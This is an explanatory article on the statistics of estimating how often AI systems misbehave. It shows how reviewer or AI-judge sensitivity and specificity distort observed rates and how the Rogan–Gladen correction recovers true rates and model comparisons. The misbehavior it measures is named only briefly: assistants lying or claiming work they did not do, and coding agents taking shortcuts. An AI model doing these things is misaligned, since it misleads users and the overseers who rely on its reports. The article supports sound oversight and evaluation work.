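# Correcting AI misbehavior rates for reviewer sensitivity and specificity

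## How reviewer errors change the observed rate of a rare behavior

The misbehavior rate of an AI system is the share of its conversations in which it lies, cheats or does something else its developers have ruled out. Nobody can read every conversation, so developers and outside auditors estimate the rate from a random sample. Reviewers, who may be people, panels of people or other AI models, answer the same yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether the assistant claimed to have done work that it had not done. The share of yeses is the estimated rate. But reviewers miss some conversations that contain the misbehavior and flag some that don't, so the share they flag differs from the share that contains it. For a rare behavior, the flagged share can easily be ten times too high.

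Most of the mathematics comes from epidemiology, where imperfect tests for disease have long caused the same problem. The best-known tool is an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which calculates the share of people who are ill from the share who test positive. Bayesian models make the same correction and propagate the uncertainty. Both methods use the same equation, which gives the observed rate in terms of the true rate and the reviewer's error rates.

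### The review task and its terms

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a review of this kind at OpenAI. They collected responses from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then decided whether each response contained any behavior it considered misaligned. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked narrower questions. They gave an AI grader a separate prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior and had it label only the assistant's final turn. They therefore counted turns, whereas another study might count whole conversations. Misbehavior rates and reviewer error rates are both hard to interpret unless the unit is specified.

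The true rate, θ, is the share of units that contain the misbehavior, and the observed rate, p, is the share that reviewers flag. A reviewer makes an error when their label for a unit differs from its *reference label*, the label treated as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human verdicts as reference labels and assumes that the humans have already resolved their disagreements. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) counts rule-breaking posts on Pinterest and uses policy specialists' labels.

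Two probabilities describe the reviewer's accuracy. *Sensitivity* (Se), called recall in machine learning, is the probability that the reviewer flags a unit that contains the misbehavior. *Specificity* (Sp) is the probability that the reviewer passes a unit that does not contain it. The *false-positive rate*, 1 − Sp, is the share of clean units that the reviewer wrongly flags.

*Precision*, called the positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged units that really contain the misbehavior. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Statistics Notes*, stress that sensitivity and specificity do not supply it. Those two measures describe how likely a flag is when we already know whether the misbehavior is present, but someone with a flagged conversation wants to know how likely it is to contain the misbehavior.

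Suppose reviewers read n = 10,000 conversations with a true rate of 0.1%, so that ten of them contain the misbehavior. That is a realistic rate: depending on the kind of misbehavior, the graders that Williams and colleagues used flagged between about 2 and 322 of every 100,000 turns. The reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Both figures come from a calibration sample, a set of conversations that already carry reference labels. The reviewers flagged 40 of its 50 verified positives (m1 = 50) and passed 990 of its 1,000 verified negatives (m0 = 1,000). Samples of that size leave real doubt about both figures, but take them for now as exact. The expected counts are then:

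| | Misbehavior present | Misbehavior absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flag it | 8 | about 100 | about 108 |
| Reviewers pass it | 2 | about 9,890 | about 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The reviewer flags 8 of the 10 real cases, a sensitivity of 80%, and correctly passes 9,890 of the 9,990 clean ones, a specificity of about 99%. Only 8 of the 108 flags are correct, so precision is about 7%. The observed rate is 108 out of 10,000, or 1.08%, which is nearly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. Whoever runs the review sees only the totals, 108 flagged and 9,892 not flagged, and can't tell from them that 100 of the flags are mistakes.

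### From the true rate to the observed rate

A reviewer can come to flag a randomly drawn conversation by two routes. With probability θ the conversation contains the misbehavior, and the reviewer then flags it with probability Se. With probability 1 − θ it is clean, and the reviewer flags it anyway with probability 1 − Sp. No conversation can take both routes, so the probabilities add:

p = Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)

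With the example's numbers, this gives 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.0008 + 0.00999 = 0.01079, the 1.08% in the table. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) derives this misclassification equation for diagnostic tests. Lee and colleagues use it for AI judges, but their "positive" is a correct answer, so θ is a model's accuracy, and correct answers are seldom rare.

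Multiplying out the brackets makes the behavior of the equation easier to see:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, where J = Se + Sp − 1

The observed rate is a linear function of the true rate θ. It equals the false-positive rate when there is no misbehavior and rises with slope J, known as Youden's J, which is the probability that the reviewer flags a real case minus the probability that they flag a clean one. In the example J is 0.79, so each additional percentage point of real misbehavior adds 0.79 points to the observed rate. If the reviewer flags at random, J is 0 and the observed rate carries no information about θ. Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

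The equation treats Se and Sp as single numbers, although some lies are easier to spot than others. Dobi and colleagues let every item have its own error rates and show that the same equation holds if sensitivity is averaged over the real cases and the false-positive rate over the clean ones. (Their averages give more weight to posts that more people saw, because their rate does too.) These averages are specific to a particular body of material. Lewis and Torgerson argue that a test's accuracy depends on the population, and the point applies at least as strongly to reviewers. Human reviewers' accuracy may also depend on the true rate itself. According to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who label a stream in which positives are rare drift toward answering "negative" and miss more of the positives. The observed rate then follows a straight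 line against the true rate only as long as reviewers do not adapt to how often positives appear.

Keep the reviewers as they are and change only the true rate. In 10,000 conversations they would be expected to produce these counts:

| True rate θ | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Clean conversations flagged | Observed rate p | p ÷ θ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 8.90% | 0.89 | 90% |
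| 1% | 100 | 80 | 99 | 1.79% | 1.8 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 100 | 1.08% | 11 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 1.01% | 101 | 0.8% |

When the true rate is 10%, the reviewers undercount by about a tenth, and nine out of ten flags are right. If the true rate is 0.01%, the same reviewers, applying the same standards with equal care, overcount by a factor of 100, and more than 99% of their flags are wrong.

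Suppose a developer retrains a model and cuts its rate of lying from 0.1% to 0.01%, as in the bottom two rows. The observed rate falls only from 1.08% to 1.01%, or about seven fewer flags in this sample. Random sampling alone typically moves a count of 108 by about ten in either direction, which would hide both this improvement and a tenfold increase from 0.01% to 0.1%.

### Why false flags outweigh misses

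Missed cases lower the observed rate by (1 − Se)θ, where Se is the reviewers' sensitivity and θ is the true rate. This reduction cannot exceed θ, because reviewers cannot miss more cases than there are. False flags raise the observed rate by (1 − Sp)(1 − θ), where Sp is the reviewers' specificity. When θ is small, this increase is close to 1 − Sp, and it does not shrink as the behavior becomes rarer.

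In the example, specificity affects the observed rate far more than sensitivity does. The observed rate is 1.08%. It would fall to 1.00% if the reviewer recognized none of the real cases and rise to 1.10% if the reviewer recognized all of them, so the full range of sensitivity spans only a tenth of a percentage point. Changing specificity to 98% would raise the observed rate to 2.08%, while changing it to 99.9% would lower the rate to 0.18%.

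The same asymmetry appears in surveys of rare events. Estimates of how often American civilians use guns to defend themselves range from 108,000 to 2.5 million times a year. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of a national telephone survey, explains that because such uses are rare, a small proportion of false reports can produce a substantial overestimate, even if everyone who really used a gun in self-defense conceals it. COVID-19 antibody testing provides a milder example. Rosin, Shook-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence*, describe a blood test with 100% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If 1% of people have antibodies, nearly 2% will test positive.

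To compare the error with the thing being measured, subtract θ from both sides of the equation and divide by θ. This gives the relative bias:

(p − θ)/θ = (1 − Sp)/θ − (1 − J), where 1 − J = (1 − Se) + (1 − Sp)

In the example, 1 − J is 0.21, so the observed rate is 11% too low at a true rate of 10%, 79% too high at 1%, 979% too high at 0.1% and 9,979% too high at 0.01%. The term (1 − Sp)/θ grows without limit as θ shrinks, while 1 − J stays constant. The bias cannot go below −(1 − Se), here −20%, and reaches that limit only if every conversation contains the misbehavior.

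Better sensitivity makes the uncorrected figure slightly less accurate. If reviewers missed no cases, the relative bias at a true rate of 0.1% would rise from 979% to 999%, because the two missed cases would no longer offset two of the false flags.

A very low false-positive rate can still inflate the observed rate of a rare behavior. Dobi and colleagues consider a labeler that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean items, a tenth of the rate for the reviewers in the example. When the true rate is 0.1%, the observed rate is still 90% too high, and about half of the flagged items are clean. For this reason, they tune their labeling prompts to reduce false positives while keeping recall above a minimum.

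Somewhere between overcounting and undercounting the errors cancel. Setting the relative bias to zero gives the true rate at which this happens:

θ* = (1 − Sp)/(1 − J) = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp)

The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below θ* and too low when it is above. In the example, θ* is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. At that rate, 10,000 conversations contain 476 real cases. The reviewers miss 95 of them and wrongly flag 95 clean conversations, so the total is correct even though a fifth of the flags are wrong. θ* can take almost any value. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, which puts θ* at 75%. A close match between the reviewers' total and the truth at one true rate is therefore little evidence that the two will match at another.

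If the true rate is 0.1% and sensitivity is still 80%, the errors cancel only when the false-positive rate is 0.02%, or one mistaken flag in every 5,000 clean conversations.

### When misses do dominate

Misses can still hide most of the problem when a judge rarely flags anything, because there are few false flags to inflate the count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge, used as a quality gate for agents that carry out multi-turn transactions, that recognized only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If such a judge never flagged a clean turn and caught a fifth of the defective ones, the observed rate would be Se·θ, and the true rate would be five times as high. The paper treats its correction as an order-of-magnitude illustration, because recall over defect patterns need not equal recall over turns.

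Its stronger point is that an observed rate of zero does not by itself put an upper bound on the true rate, because a judge reports 0% both when the defect never occurs and when the judge cannot detect it. This is consistent with the bound on misses given above. Misses can lower the observed rate by at most θ, but θ is unknown, and someone who sees only p cannot tell how much was missed without evidence that the judge's sensitivity is well above zero.

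If a reviewer is at least as likely to flag a real case as a clean one, so that J is not negative, the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, cannot exceed the observed rate p. The reviewers in the example could never report 0.3%, whatever the model did, because false positives alone put them at 1% or above. The busiest grader used by Williams and colleagues flagged 322 turns in 100,000, so its specificity on that traffic must be at least about 99.7%. Some AI graders therefore do much better than 99%, but the flag count doesn't show how many of the 322 were real.

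### What "99% accurate" can mean

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, whichever kind they are:

accuracy = Se·θ + Sp(1 − θ)

Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the true rate sets the weights. Eisenberg's *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decisionmaking* explains that the accuracy of a medical test always lies between the two, and is exactly halfway when half the patients are ill. The reviewers in the example score 89.5% on a calibration set that is half misbehavior and half clean. On the real traffic, where one conversation in a thousand contains the misbehavior, they score 98.98%. They are no better at reviewing, but nearly all the conversations are now clean, so their accuracy is almost equal to their specificity.

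A reviewer who never flags anything would have even higher accuracy, despite finding none of the misbehavior. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that always answering "no" is right with probability 1 − θ, which here is 99.9%.

Even if "99% accurate" means the stricter standard of 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the result changes little. In the example, such reviewers would catch almost all ten real cases but also flag 100 clean conversations, for an observed rate of 1.10% and a precision of 9%. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, a paper on hospital alarms for deteriorating patients, plots precision for a score with these same error rates and shows that it drops quickly once fewer than a tenth of patients have the condition. At a true rate of 1%, precision is 50%, or one false alarm for every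 real case flagged.

Precision follows from the top row of the two-by-two table:

precision = Se·θ / [Se·θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ)]

Precision, the share of positive results that are right, depends on the true rate as well as the reviewer's own error rates, so a figure measured on one body of material does not carry over to another. Tests for glanders, a bacterial disease of horses, show how much precision can change. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test, Western blot* compared several tests on 3,213 samples, of which 7.9% came from infected animals, far more than in natural populations. It then calculated the precision of the four most promising tests at more natural rates. If 3% of animals are infected, between 45% and 87% of positive results are right. At 0.1%, the rate in the running example, between 2.6% and 17.8% are right.

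Lewis and Torgerson describe a farm in a part of England where tuberculosis is rare. One cow in its herd of 118 had tested positive for the disease on a skin test. Allowing for that test's errors, they estimated the herd's true rate at just under 1%. Government policy then called for testing the other animals with a blood test that had a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 96.5%. An animal that tested positive on the blood test would have had only a 20% chance of having the disease.

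False positives can also outnumber correct flags when the reviewer is an AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge assessed whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Those figures may not apply to spotting lies, which is a different task, but a reviewer with the same error rates would flag about 328 of the 10,000 conversations in the example, nine of them correctly. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar drop in precision among detectors of AI-generated images at a true rate of 1%. An ensemble, which combines several detectors, had a precision of 13%, compared with 57% for a detector called AIDE-PROGAN, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high.

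Low precision also distorts what people conclude about the flagged cases. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner imagine a survey of 19,500 citizens and 500 non-citizens in which one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong box. About 19 citizens are then counted as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote and no non-citizens do, the survey will show about 13 non-citizen voters, all of them misclassified citizens. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner argued that such errors fully explain an earlier finding that some non-citizens vote in American elections. Richman, Earnest and Chattha, who made that finding, disagree. In *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking* (2016), they report that significant evidence of non-citizen voting remains after several checks for response error. The dispute is about how many of the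 survey's apparent non-citizens were misclassified, and the imagined case shows that a few are enough to create the appearance of non-citizen voting. The problem is far worse in the AI example, where errors make up 93% of the flagged conversations, compared with under 4% of the apparent non-citizens in the imagined survey. An analyst who reads those 108 conversations to learn when the model lies, or which users it lies to, will mostly be studying conversations in which it told the truth.

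## The Rogan–Gladen correction

We can estimate how many conversations contain the misbehavior without knowing which of the 108 flags are mistakes. If we know the observed rate and how often the reviewers make each kind of error, we can solve the misclassification equation for the true rate.

### Solving for the true rate

Start from the equation in its multiplied-out form:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ

Subtract the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, from both sides:

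p − (1 − Sp) = J·θ

Divide both sides by J, which is Se + Sp − 1:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The subtraction removes the expected false flags, and the division scales up the remainder to account for missed cases. In the running example, subtracting 1% from 1.079% leaves 0.079%, and dividing that by 0.79 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

The divisor is 0.79 instead of 0.80, the share of real cases the reviewers catch, because the subtraction removes slightly too much. It takes away 1% of all 10,000 conversations, or 100 flags, but the 9,990 clean conversations produce only 99.9 false flags. The extra 0.1 reduces the eight correct flags to 7.9, and dividing by 0.79 corrects for this, giving exactly ten cases.

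Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, derives the same result in counts, which is often the easier form to use:

real cases = (flags − false-positive rate × total) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

An actual review produces a whole number of flags, and with 108 the estimate is 8/0.79, or 10.1 cases. Each additional flag adds 1.27 cases, so ten more, which could easily occur by chance, would more than double the estimate.

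Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey of HIV in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people, so its sensitivity was 94.1% and its specificity 96.9%. The corrected rate is 2.4%, less than half the observed rate. Nearly all of that reduction comes from a single false positive among 32 people, which is little evidence for such a large correction.

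Lee and colleagues extend the correction to judges that sort conversations into several categories, such as lying, cheating and neither. They replace the two error rates with a matrix of the probabilities that the judge assigns each label to each true category, and then invert it. They tested this on simulated grades for 1,000 conference papers, using a judge that tended to avoid extreme grades. The judge put about 312 papers in the "weak accept" category, where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced the figure to about 265. The extension requires a larger calibration sample, because every category needs enough verified examples. The matrix can't be inverted if its determinant, which equals J when there are two categories, is zero.

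### Origins and names

The formula is older than its usual name. In 1968, Gullen, Bearman and Johnson remarked in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* that a researcher who could specify the error rates could calculate the true disease rates from the observed ones. They wrote out formulas only for the difference between two groups, and credited the simplest of these to a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb. In *Content Analysis*, a set of lecture slides on classifying text, King credits the solution for a single rate to Levy and Kass (1970).

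Walter Rogan, a physician, and Beth Gladen, a biostatistician, published their version eight years later in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper discussed the minimum that a procedure must achieve to count as a test, showed that the frequency of positive results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment and a formula for its standard error. Marchevsky published on the same correction in 1979, so Balayla (2024), in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, calls it "Marchevsky, Rogan and Gladen's method", though most authors leave Marchevsky out.

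Machine learning researchers call the same formula the *adjusted count*. Forman, then at Hewlett-Packard Labs, wanted to know how many documents in a collection belonged to a category, such as how many news articles each month concerned terrorism, but did not need to identify them. He compared methods on 21 text-classification tasks. When 20% of the test documents were positive, the adjusted count approached 20% as the classifier's training set gained positive examples. The unadjusted count never settled at 20%, because a classifier's false positives and false negatives cancel only at one particular share of positives. With only ten positive training examples, however, both estimates were well below 20%, an early sign of the problems rare categories cause.

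Political scientists encountered the problem when they began using computers to classify blogs and speeches. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warn that a method can classify a high percentage of individual documents correctly and still give badly biased estimates of the share of documents in each category.

Lee and colleagues brought the correction to AI judges in late 2025. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, point out that Lee's estimator is the classic one of Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists it under another name, the "noisy hypothesis testing" estimator, and writes it with true- and false-positive rates, as Forman did. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies it to an AI judge's verdicts on 65,704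 pairs of comments about scientific papers.

### What the correction assumes

The correction accounts for wrong labels but not for a skewed sample. If a developer reviews only conversations that users complained about, the formula estimates the misbehavior rate among those conversations. Weighting the sample before applying the correction can often undo a known skew. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants had refused the test, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled those who refused, which raised the observed rate to 5.4% and the corrected rate to 2.5%. Weighting first is valid if the test's errors do not depend on the characteristics used for weighting. If they do, each group needs its own sensitivity and specificity.

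The error rates used in the correction must also match the reviewers' error rates on the conversations under review, counted in the same units. The true misbehavior rate can differ freely between the calibration sample and the traffic. Lee and colleagues checked this in a simulation that held a model's true accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the calibration sample from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed close to 50%, while the other estimators they tried drifted away from it.

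That property matters a great deal for rare behavior, because misbehavior is usually far more common in a calibration sample than in real traffic. In the running example, 50 of the 1,050 calibration conversations (4.8%) are positive, compared with 0.1% of the traffic. Reviewers flagged 40 of those positives and 10 of the negatives, so 80% of their calibration flags were correct. An analyst who applied that 80% to the 108 flags in the traffic would estimate that 86 were real cases, when only eight were.

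How much damage does a mismatch do? Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results from using one AI model's error rates to correct another's score. The algebra is the same for any mismatch:

error in the corrected rate = [θ·ΔSe − (1 − θ)·ΔSp] / J

Here ΔSe and ΔSp are the reviewers' actual sensitivity and specificity on the traffic minus the values assumed in the correction, and J is calculated from the assumed values. If the reviewers catch only 70% of real cases but the analyst assumes 80%, the corrected rate is 0.087%, only slightly below the true 0.1%. But if they wrongly flag 1.1% of clean conversations and the analyst assumes 1%, the corrected rate is 0.23%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity shifts the corrected rate about ten times as far as an error of ten points in sensitivity, because in every 10,000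 conversations the specificity error applies to the 9,990 clean ones and the sensitivity error only to the ten real cases.

Mismatches of a tenth of a point are hard to rule out. Lee and colleagues warn that length, style or the type of prompt may affect a judge differently in different datasets. The study of AI reviewers estimated error rates from a calibration sample built around AI-written comments, then applied them to pairs of human comments as well. The study describes the assumption that these rates carry over as plausible but untested.

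The last requirement is that J is not zero. If it is, reviewers flag real cases and clean conversations equally often, and the misclassification equation reduces to p = 1 − Sp. Every true rate from 0% to 100% then predicts the same observed rate, and the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero. A larger sample would only estimate the reviewers' flagging rate more precisely. J is zero for a judge that flags everything, and also for one that flags nothing, which has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so *Catching One in Five* does not correct a batch in which its judge reported no defects. When J is close to zero, the division is possible but magnifies every error in the numerator.

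A negative J means that reviewers flag clean conversations more often than real cases. Rogan and Gladen would not have called such a procedure a test, but it still carries information. As Forman explains, one could swap the reviewers' yeses and noes and correct the result in the usual way. The swap changes p to 1 − p, Se to 1 − Se and Sp to 1 − Sp, so the estimate becomes

θ = (1 − p − Sp) / (1 − Se − Sp)

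Swapping the reviewers' labels when J is negative is unnecessary, because it only reverses the signs of the numerator and denominator, which cancel. For example, if reviewers flag 20% of real cases and 30% of clean conversations, J is −0.1. At a true rate of 10%, they flag 29% of all conversations, and the original formula gives (0.29 − 0.30)/(−0.1) = 10%. An evaluator who finds a negative J should first check whether someone has coded the answers backwards.

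### The cap on the false-positive rate

Reviewers with a positive J cannot have a false-positive rate above the observed rate, since J·θ is never negative. Nor can the observed rate exceed their sensitivity, the value it reaches when every conversation contains the misbehavior. Together:

1 − Sp ≤ p ≤ Se

Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with an observed rate of 30%. A test that does better than chance must then have a specificity of at least 70% and a sensitivity of at least 30%, and analysts trying a range of plausible error rates should discard any that break these limits. For rare behavior, the limit on specificity is strong, but the limit on sensitivity is almost useless. The reviewers in the example must have a specificity above about 99%, but their sensitivity need only be above about 1%.

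This cap on the false-positive rate also requires no reference labels. If reviewers flag none of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, and they do no worse than chance, their false-positive rate on that traffic is very probably below 0.03%. To establish the same cap from a calibration sample, an evaluator would need about 10,000 verified negatives, none of them flagged. The 1,000 in the running example are too few to establish a rate that low. However, a low cap does not show that the reviewers are good, because reviewers who flag nothing may be unable to detect the misbehavior.

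If the sensitivity is known, the observed rate also limits the true rate. The number of false flags cannot be negative, so Se·θ cannot exceed p, and θ is at most p/Se. With an observed rate of 1.079% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if every flag is wrong, to 1.35%, if every flag is right, depending on the specificity.

If the false-positive rate estimated from the calibration sample is higher than the observed rate, the corrected rate is negative. This can happen by chance, or because the reviewer's error rates on the calibration sample differ from those on the traffic.

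### Differences between two models

Developers often care less about a model's misbehavior rate than about whether a new model is better than an old one. Let A and B be two models that the same reviewers judge with the same error rates. Write the misclassification equation for each and subtract:

p_A − p_B = [(1 − Sp) + J·θ_A] − [(1 − Sp) + J·θ_B] = J·(θ_A − θ_B)

The false-positive rates cancel, which leaves

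θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B) / J

If model A lies in 0.2% of conversations and model B in 0.1%, the observed rates are 1.158% and 1.079%. These differ by 0.079 percentage points, and dividing by 0.79 gives the true difference of 0.1 percentage points.

This makes a difference far easier to correct than a single rate. When the analyst in the earlier example assumes a false-positive rate of 1% instead of the true 1.1%, the corrected rate for model B more than doubles, but the corrected difference only changes from 0.1 to 0.0999 points. Gullen and colleagues also conclude from the formula that reviewer error never makes the expected difference larger than the true one, since J cannot exceed 1. If each kind of error occurs less than half the time, the expected difference also has the right sign, even if nobody has measured the error rates.

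All of this depends on the judge having the same error rates for both models, and Fiedler describes a case where they were far from equal. Two AI judges assessed answers by the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with correct answers counted as positives. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but one judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero, because dividing by J magnified a difference that came from the judge. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was better.

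When a behavior is rare, a much smaller mismatch is enough. Suppose both models lie in 0.1% of conversations, but reviewers wrongly flag 1.1% of A's clean conversations and 1.0% of B's, perhaps because A's answers are longer and give them more to object to. After correction, A appears to lie 0.13 percentage points more often than B, a difference larger than their true rate.

Comparisons between kinds of conversation have another source of error because conversations may be sorted into the wrong kind. For example, a developer might compare how often a model cheats in coding and in other work, using a second AI model to decide which conversations are about coding. Gullen and colleagues calculated the effect when errors in sorting conversations are independent of errors in detecting cheating. If all the error rates are 10% and half the conversations are really about coding, the observed difference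 in cheating rates is 64% of the true difference, compared with 80% if the sorting were perfect.

### Ratios and percentage changes

Claims of progress usually take the form of a ratio, such as "half as many lies as the previous model". False flags distort ratios much more than differences, because they add the same amount to both observed rates:

p_A / p_B = [(1 − Sp) + J·θ_A] / [(1 − Sp) + J·θ_B]

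Adding the same positive number above and below the line pulls a ratio towards 1. In the example, the true rate falls by half, from 0.2% to 0.1%, while the observed rate goes from about 1.16% to 1.08%, a fall of 7%. The rarer the behavior, the more completely the improvement disappears:

| True rate falls from | to | Observed rate falls from | to | Observed percentage fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
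| 20% | 10% | 16.8% | 8.9% | 47% |
| 2% | 1% | 2.58% | 1.79% | 31% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.158% | 1.079% | 7% |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 1.016% | 1.008% | 0.8% |

To recover the true ratio, subtract the false-positive rate from each observed rate before dividing:

θ_A / θ_B = [p_A − (1 − Sp)] / [p_B − (1 − Sp)]

J cancels in the ratio of the two corrected rates, so sensitivity does not affect the ratio as long as it is the same for both models. With no false positives, even reviewers who missed four lies in five would report the right ratio. But specificity, which hardly affects a difference, strongly affects the ratio. With observed rates of 1.158% and 1.079%, an assumed false-positive rate of 1% gives the correct ratio of 2, while 0.9% gives 1.4 and 1.05% gives 3.7. The same observed rates could thus support a claim that the new model lies 31% less often than the old one or 73% less often, and the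 calibration sample of 1,000 negatives is too small to estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough to rule out either.

If J is positive and the reviewers' error rates are the same for both models, the true percentage fall is at least as large as the uncorrected one, apart from sampling error. A developer whose flags drop by 30% between two models can therefore report a true improvement of at least 30% without knowing the reviewers' sensitivity or specificity, but only if it has reason to believe that neither changed with the model.

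## Measuring reviewers' sensitivity and specificity

The correction requires estimates of reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, and Edwards and colleagues suggest that a lack of suitable estimates may be the largest barrier to using it. The hard part is finding calibration conversations that have correct reference labels and resemble the traffic under review. Once these are available, counting reviewers' errors is easy.

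### Finding verified positives

The most direct design is to draw conversations at random from the traffic and have experts decide which contain the misbehavior. The sample is representative but contains very few positives. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of software that searches medical records for a disease affecting 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 patients would include about ten who are ill. If the software recognized nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 60% to 99.5%. For a behavior with a true rate of 0.1%, experts would have to read about 50,000 conversations to find 50 positives.

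A common shortcut is to check equal numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, which turns up more positives but biases both error rates. If experts check all 108 flagged conversations in the example and 108 of the 9,892 that reviewers passed, they will find the eight real cases among the flags but probably neither of the two that reviewers missed, so sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Specificity will appear to be only 52%, because the experts see 100 wrongly flagged conversations and 108 correctly passed ones. Each passed conversation they check represents about 92 that reviewers passed, and weighting it by 92 brings the specificity estimate back to 99%. Weighting does little for sensitivity, because about 45 times out of 46 the sample will contain no missed case and the estimate will still be 100%. Otherwise, a single missed case will count 92 times and reduce the estimate to 8%.

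Evaluators can also collect positives and negatives from different places, as in the running example. Medical researchers call this a case-control design. A study in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* used this design to evaluate hearing tests at school entry because so few children have hearing loss. The design provides sensitivity and specificity but not precision, which depends on how many positives and negatives the evaluator chose to include. It also tends to overstate the test's performance. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* compared several design shortcomings in medical validation studies and found that case-control sampling was associated with the largest overestimates.

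### Experts, panels and planted cases

Experts often disagree. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in remote sensing. Experts can also be worse than the reviewer they are checking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an AI grader that looked for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors. An evaluator who took the human labels as correct would have counted some of the real errors the grader found as false positives.

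Rechecking cases where human labelers and the reviewer disagree is sensible, but it biases the result if evaluators don't also recheck cases where they agree. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested an AI judge that looks for invented software packages and functions in code. The researchers labeled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then rechecked every response where they and the judge disagreed. A label could change only to match the judge, so rechecking could only raise the judge's measured accuracy. Mistakes that both the researchers and the judge had made stayed in the data. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would show how common such mistakes are.

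A label check can also include too few of the clean labels, which matter most to the correction when a behavior is rare. For *hacktrace* (2026), which detects coding agents that take shortcuts instead of solving the problem, an outside annotator labeled 305 transcripts without seeing the existing labels and agreed with 97% of them on whether the agent had taken a shortcut. But a rule had labeled only 30 of those transcripts clean. The annotator confirmed all 30, which would happen about 4% of the time even if one clean label in ten were wrong.

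Panels reduce errors that their members make independently. If three people each catch 80% of real cases and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones, a majority vote catches 90% and wrongly flags only 0.03%. In practice, panel members tend to make the same mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 AI models check whether labels were valid, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid ones. If the models had erred independently, all 14 would have missed the same invalid label only about 4% of the time, even if each had missed 80% of the invalid labels.

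Some statistical models estimate error rates from repeated judgments without reference labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does this with a latent class model, which treats the true label as unknown and infers it from the pattern of judgments. The paper acknowledges that this approach is more vulnerable to wrong modeling assumptions than methods that use verified labels. Judgments alone also cannot reveal a kind of lie that every reviewer misses.

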